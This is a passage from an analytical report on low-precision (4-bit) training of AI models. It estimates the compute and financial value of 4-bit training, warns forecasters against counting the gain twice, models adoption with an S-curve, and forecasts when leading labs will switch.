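| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 10 weeks | 9 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 5–6 months | 1.7 years |

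A 20% gain from 4-bit training therefore equals about six weeks of growth in frontier training compute, and would be hard to notice from the size of the largest models alone.

It looks more valuable financially, because most of the growth in training compute comes from spending more. The same 20% is worth about half a year of improvement in chip performance per dollar. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that went to research and training, as in 2025, making this half 10% more productive would be worth about $2.5 billion a year, easily enough to pay for a large team of engineers working on number formats.

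A one-time gain will also matter more if growth slows. Annual growth in the computing power of newly sold chips has already fallen from about 6 times in 2023 to 2.5 times. The leading labs have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI expects this can continue for only a few more years, because the labs will run out of chips to take over from others. After that, they would have to rely more on better chips and more efficient training.

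Further halvings of precision are unlikely to turn this one-time gain into a trend. A 2-bit number can take at most four values, and the evidence that training works with the fifteen values of a 4-bit format is recent. The speed gain would also be small. In NVIDIA's B200 test, about half of a BF16 run's time went to work that runs faster at lower precision. Based on that share, moving from 16 to 8 bits makes training 1.33 times as fast, and moving from 8 to 4 makes it another 1.19 times as fast. Going from 4 to 2 bits would add only a factor of 1.11, even if the chip's peak speed doubled again and the model didn't get worse. Better software could increase all of these gains, but each halving would still add less than the one before.

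### Counting the gain twice

Forecasts of AI progress usually multiply the growth of computing power by the growth of algorithmic efficiency, which is how much less compute it takes to reach the same result. The gain from 4-bit training could be included in either, so forecasters can easily count it twice.

Suppose a lab has a cluster worth a million H100-equivalents in 8 bits, and switching to 4 bits makes its training 1.2 times as fast with no loss of quality. An analyst who counts by 8-bit speed would record the same compute and a 20% gain in efficiency, which looks like better algorithms or software. Another analyst might rate the cluster at 1.2 million H100-equivalents and record no gain in efficiency. Both get a total gain of 1.2 times. Combining the second analyst's compute figure with the first's efficiency figure counts the gain twice and gives 1.44. The error is much larger if GB300s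 are rated at their 4-bit peak, which is 3 times their 8-bit peak, because 3 × 1.2 gives 3.6.

Estimates of training runs can go wrong in the same way. Analysts often multiply a cluster's peak speed by the length of the run and an assumed utilization, the share of the peak that the chips achieve. Dean assumes 40%. That is about right for NVIDIA's 8-bit run of the 405-billion-weight model on GB300s, which reached 42% of the 8-bit peak. The 4-bit run was faster but reached only 24% of the 4-bit peak. Assuming 40% of the 4-bit peak would overestimate the compute used in that run by about 65%, and assuming 40% of the 8-bit peak would underestimate it by about 45%.

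Counting 6 operations per weight and token avoids this problem, since the result is the same in every format. The count already includes the extra tokens that a faster run can process, so adding a separate bonus for 4-bit speed would count that gain twice. It only needs correcting for the loss gap, because a 4-bit operation counts the same as an 8-bit one.

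## How fast 4-bit training could spread among frontier labs

If 4-bit training spreads roughly as earlier formats did, most leading labs will run the forward pass of their flagship models in 4 bits by about the end of 2027 and pretrain fully in 4 bits about a year later. The second date is much less certain, with perhaps a one-in-three chance that most of these labs still won't be pretraining fully in 4 bits at the end of 2031.

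### A curve from earlier formats

In Epoch AI's adoption study, FP16 and BF16 reached half of models around year three and became the default within five years. An S-shaped (logistic) curve can pass through both points. If "default" means 90% of new models, the share after t years is

share = 3^(t − 3) / (1 + 3^(t − 3))

The ratio of adopters to non-adopters triples every year, so the share of adopters rises from about 4% at the start to 10% after one year, 25% after two, 50% after three, 75% after four and 90% after five.

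Epoch AI doesn't tie year zero to a particular event, so choosing the start date requires judgement. The table uses three candidates: the arrival of Blackwell chips around the start of 2025, NVIDIA's recipe of September 2025, and NVIDIA's presentation of the 550-billion-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra in June 2026.

| Start of the curve | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | Half of new models | 90% of new models |
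|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell chips, January 2025 | 25% | 50% | 75% | January 2028 | January 2030 |
| NVIDIA's recipe, September 2025 | 13% | 30% | 57% | Autumn 2028 | Autumn 2030 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, June 2026 | 6% | 16% | 37% | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |

Choosing the latest start instead of the earliest delays every milestone by about a year and a half and cuts the forecast for the end of 2027 from 50% to 16%.

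The history of FP8 helps to choose between the two starting points. The first FP8 chips shipped in late 2022, and a curve that started then would have reached about 37% of new models by May 2025. That seems too high, because Epoch AI described FP8 training as only just emerging at that time, and IFP wrote in December 2025 that most models were still trained in 16-bit formats. A curve that starts in November 2023 with Inflection-2, the first large FP8 model, gives a more plausible 16% for the same month.

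June 2026 is the best of the three start dates for full 4-bit training because Nemotron 3 Ultra is the 4-bit counterpart of Inflection-2. The Blackwell date already looks wrong because it implies that a quarter of new models are now trained in 4 bits, but only a handful of large cases have been published.

### From all models to the leading labs

The curve counts all notable models, but early adopters tend to be near the frontier, so the leading labs should be ahead of it. Two extreme cases give a range for when half of the leading labs will have switched. If developers switched strictly in order of compute, with the most compute first, half of the largest tenth of models would have switched once the overall share reached 5%, which the June 2026 curve reaches in October 2026. If the leading labs were no faster than everyone else, half of them would switch by mid-2029. The midpoint of this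 range is early 2028.

Labs are unlikely to adopt 4-bit training in a strict order. Inflection AI, a start-up, trained in FP8 in 2023, while Meta first trained a Llama model in FP8 in 2025.

September 2025 is a more reasonable start date for 4-bit forward training. Forward training needs less new evidence because the gradients stay at higher precision, and labs were already trying to run finished models in FP4. The same calculation from that date gives a midpoint of mid-2027. The date for forward training can't be later than the date for full 4-bit training, since a model trained fully in 4 bits also has a 4-bit forward pass.

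### Published forecasts

Few forecasters have put a date on 4-bit training. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected a date for FP8, about 2028, but none for 4-bit. In December 2025 IFP expected FP8 to remain the norm in training "for the foreseeable future". The closest thing to a survey is IFP's account of its talks with industry experts, who considered the question open.

*Model size scaling in 2023–2031* (Nesov, 2026) gives the most specific forecast, which is also the most sceptical. It estimates the largest pretraining run of each year, up to 2.2 × 10^29 operations for a model released in 2031. Nesov assumes 8-bit arithmetic throughout because NVIDIA's Rubin chips are so fast at it. But his main estimates of model size assume that labs will store the finished models' weights in 4 bits. If he is right about both, labs will have a strong reason to train with a 4-bit forward pass, or at least with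 4-bit rounding, even if they never compute gradients in 4 bits.

*Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* forecasts that training compute will grow by a factor of 2,000 to 10,000 between 2022 and 2030. The number format is one of several sources of uncertainty, and the high end includes a move from BF16 to NVFP4. A GB200's rated speed is four times as high in NVFP4 as in BF16, which could explain most of the fivefold range. The speedup of about 1.6 times that NVIDIA measured on 8-billion-weight models would explain less than a third of the range on a logarithmic scale.

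These forecasts fit poorly with the S-curve. If FP8 becomes standard only in 2028 and 4-bit formats reach half of new models in 2029, FP8 would be the default only briefly. Either the curve overestimates how fast 4-bit training will spread, or many developers will skip 8-bit training.

Developers outside the leading labs could plausibly skip FP8 and move straight from BF16 to NVFP4. A developer who still trains in BF16 gains more speed from NVFP4 than one who already uses FP8.

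### What could make adoption faster

The most obvious reason to switch is to save money. IFP expected frontier companies to gain the most because they spend the most on training. The engineering work costs about the same whatever the size of the cluster, while the savings grow with the cluster. A lab that can't get more chips at any price has an even stronger incentive to switch.

Labs can also try 4-bit training in experiments first, where a failure loses them little. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. But labs run many of these experiments to predict how a flagship model will behave, so a lab that experiments in 4 bits and trains its flagship in 8 has to check that the results carry over.

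The supply of suitable chips will soon stop limiting 4-bit training at labs that use NVIDIA hardware. IFP found that recent chip generations were used for frontier training for about four years, a pattern that would keep Hopper chips in use through 2026. NVIDIA also now releases a new generation roughly every year, instead of every two or three years. Its newest, Rubin, was generally available by November 2026, according to NVIDIA (2026).

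But newer chips don't always make 4 bits more attractive. From the GB300 to Rubin, peak speed rose by a factor of 2.3 in 4 bits and 3.5 in 8 bits. Rubin's peak speed in 8 bits is now higher than the GB300's in 4 (17.5 against 15 PFLOPS). In the November 2026 MLPerf round, 1,024 Rubin GPUs finished the DeepSeek-V3 test in 4.14 minutes, while the same number of GB300s took 8.03. That is a bigger gain than anyone has published for switching from 8 bits to 4, so labs that can buy Rubins may feel little urgency to switch.

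Ready-made software makes 4-bit training easier to try. NVIDIA has built its recipe into Transformer Engine, its library for low-precision training, and offers versions for several training frameworks. NVIDIA's *Using NVFP4 Low-Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* describes the recipes as ready for production and tests them on 8-billion-weight models trained on a trillion tokens. In one of those tests, the NVFP4 model scored 45.64 on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, against 45.98 for BF16. *Dory1.0-4B* used the Transformer Engine recipe instead of a custom one. This software probably helps the leading labs less than others, because they have large teams to write training code.

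AI agents could speed up the leading labs' move to 4-bit training too. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* discloses extensive use of OpenAI's Codex to write code and run experiments. Hu, the sole author of the fusion study, also used AI tools for code and experiments. These tools are well suited to much of the work that holds back 4-bit training, including writing fast conversion software, adapting it to another chip and comparing dozens of recipes.

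Agents can't shorten every step of adoption, because a comparison of recipes may need hundreds of billions of training tokens before the ranking settles, and a flagship run still takes months. If agents nevertheless doubled the pace of adoption from the start of 2027, the June 2026 curve would reach half of new models in spring 2028 instead of mid-2029.

### What could make it slower

The main obstacle is that the gain over 8-bit training is still small. Thinking Machines Lab gained 8% in pretraining from a 4-bit forward pass, and full 4-bit training has typically gained 20 to 40%, before any allowance for lost quality. The move to mixture-of-experts models also limits the benefit. NVIDIA explains that each token needs less arithmetic in these models, so communication between GPUs increasingly limits how well training scales, and faster multiplication doesn't speed up communication.

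In the June 2026 MLPerf round, CoreWeave, which rents out GPU clusters, set the record for DeepSeek-V3 with a time of 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GB300s. All three of its GB300 entries for that model ran in MXFP8, an 8-bit format, even though the chips do 4-bit arithmetic faster. NVIDIA's list of improvements for DeepSeek-V3 includes moving attention and the output layer from 16 bits to MXFP8. Both companies wanted the fastest possible time, so NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, probably offered too little extra speed on this model or made the quality target too hard to reach. They may also have run out of time to tune it.

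Finishing training in higher precision reduces the gain further. Dory's developers planned to run the last quarter in BF16, which would lower the whole run's speedup over BF16 from 20% to about 14%.

A failed flagship run could cost far more than 4-bit arithmetic saves. Suppose a run takes three months in 8 bits and 4-bit arithmetic makes it 1.2 times as fast. The lab saves about two weeks. If rounding ruins the model and the lab finds out only at the end, it has to repeat the run in 8 bits and loses two and a half months. The gamble breaks even when the probability of such a failure is

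p = 1 − 1/S

where S is the speedup. That is 17% for S = 1.2 and only 7% for S = 1.08. A cautious lab would want the risk to be far below these limits, because a late model can also cost it customers.

Most failures would set a lab back less than this. When Nemotron 3 Ultra diverged, NVIDIA rolled training back by about a trillion tokens in a 20-trillion-token run. The main danger is damage that appears late and that switching to higher precision can't repair. As Agrusa and colleagues point out, many promising 4-bit techniques remain untested beyond small models and short runs, so a lab with a new architecture would have to do much of the testing itself.

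Labs that use several kinds of chip have to repeat part of that work for each one. Anthropic is in the most awkward position, because it would have to wait until at least the second half of 2027 for Trainium chips that are faster in 4 bits. Google has the TPU 8t for 4-bit training but still relies on older chips too. In the November 2026 MLPerf round, it pretrained a model on 8,192 of its previous-generation Ironwood TPUs, which have no faster 4-bit floating-point mode. It also submitted results on NVIDIA GPUs.

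As reinforcement learning grows, a 4-bit forward pass becomes more valuable and 4-bit gradients become less so. Thinking Machines Lab rated the importance of speed at each stage from one to three. It gave three to generating answers, two to each pass of pretraining, and one to computing gradients in reinforcement learning. For those gradients, it gave avoiding bias the top rating.

If a lab splits its training time equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and full 4-bit arithmetic makes only the pretraining half 1.2 times as fast, its total training speeds up by just 9%. Dean projected in 2025 that leading companies would shift compute away from pretraining and spend about 20% of their compute on generating synthetic data by 2027. Generating this data also needs only forward passes.

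Some companies already use 4-bit precision this way. Cognition, which makes AI coding agents, told NVIDIA that NVFP4 had significantly sped up its large-scale reinforcement learning.

### Dates for forward and full 4-bit training

The estimates below cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Forward training counts if a lab uses it in either the pretraining or the reinforcement learning of a flagship model. Full training counts only if it covers most of the pretraining. The dates are judgements that start from the S-curve. They refer to actual use, which outsiders may not learn about for another year or more.

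| Milestone | 4-bit forward training | Full 4-bit pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| First of the five labs | By mid-2027, possibly already | During 2027, possibly already |
| Three of the five, if it catches on | Around the end of 2027 | Around the end of 2028 |
| Chance of fewer than three by the end of 2031 | About 10% | About one in three |

The forward estimate is half a year later than the midpoint from the curve, mainly because Anthropic's chips and the small gain in pretraining should delay the spread of 4-bit training. It will probably still spread to some extent, because a lab that serves its models in 4 bits and spends heavily on reinforcement learning has good reasons to adopt it.

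The delay for full 4-bit pretraining is most of a year. AI agents could eliminate that delay by making recipes more reliable and the surrounding software faster. The one-in-three chance that full 4-bit pretraining doesn't catch on reflects the possibility that Nesov is right. If later chips keep improving 8-bit speed as much as Rubin did, and communication remains the bottleneck, labs could reasonably decide that 4-bit gradients aren't worth the trouble.

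### What would show that labs are switching

The best evidence of adoption would be a technical report from a leading lab that describes the arithmetic used in pretraining, not just the format of the released weights. The first such report may well describe a smaller open model, since labs disclose more about those.

Chip specifications could provide an earlier signal, because chipmakers plan for what their largest customers will need in a few years. NVIDIA has already cut support for one format, giving the B300 only a small fraction of the B200's 8-bit integer speed. A similar cut to 8-bit floating-point speed would be strong evidence that large customers no longer needed that format for training, but NVIDIA raised that speed in Rubin. Amazon's targets for Trainium4 favour 4 bits, but a higher 4-bit speed alone is weaker evidence, since it also helps to run finished models.

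Default settings in training software would show what ordinary developers do. Developers still have to opt in to NVFP4, and NVIDIA's MaxText recipe uses it for only part of the network. Adoption would be much further along if the standard configurations for large mixture-of-experts models used NVFP4 by default and no longer needed a final phase in higher precision.

In November 2025, NVIDIA made what it called the industry's first FP4 training submissions to the MLPerf benchmark. It used NVFP4 in every language-model test of that round, but none of those tests included a large mixture-of-experts model. The fastest entries for DeepSeek-V3, which is such a model, use MXFP8. If they moved to a 4-bit format, that would show a real speed advantage on the kind of model that leading labs train.
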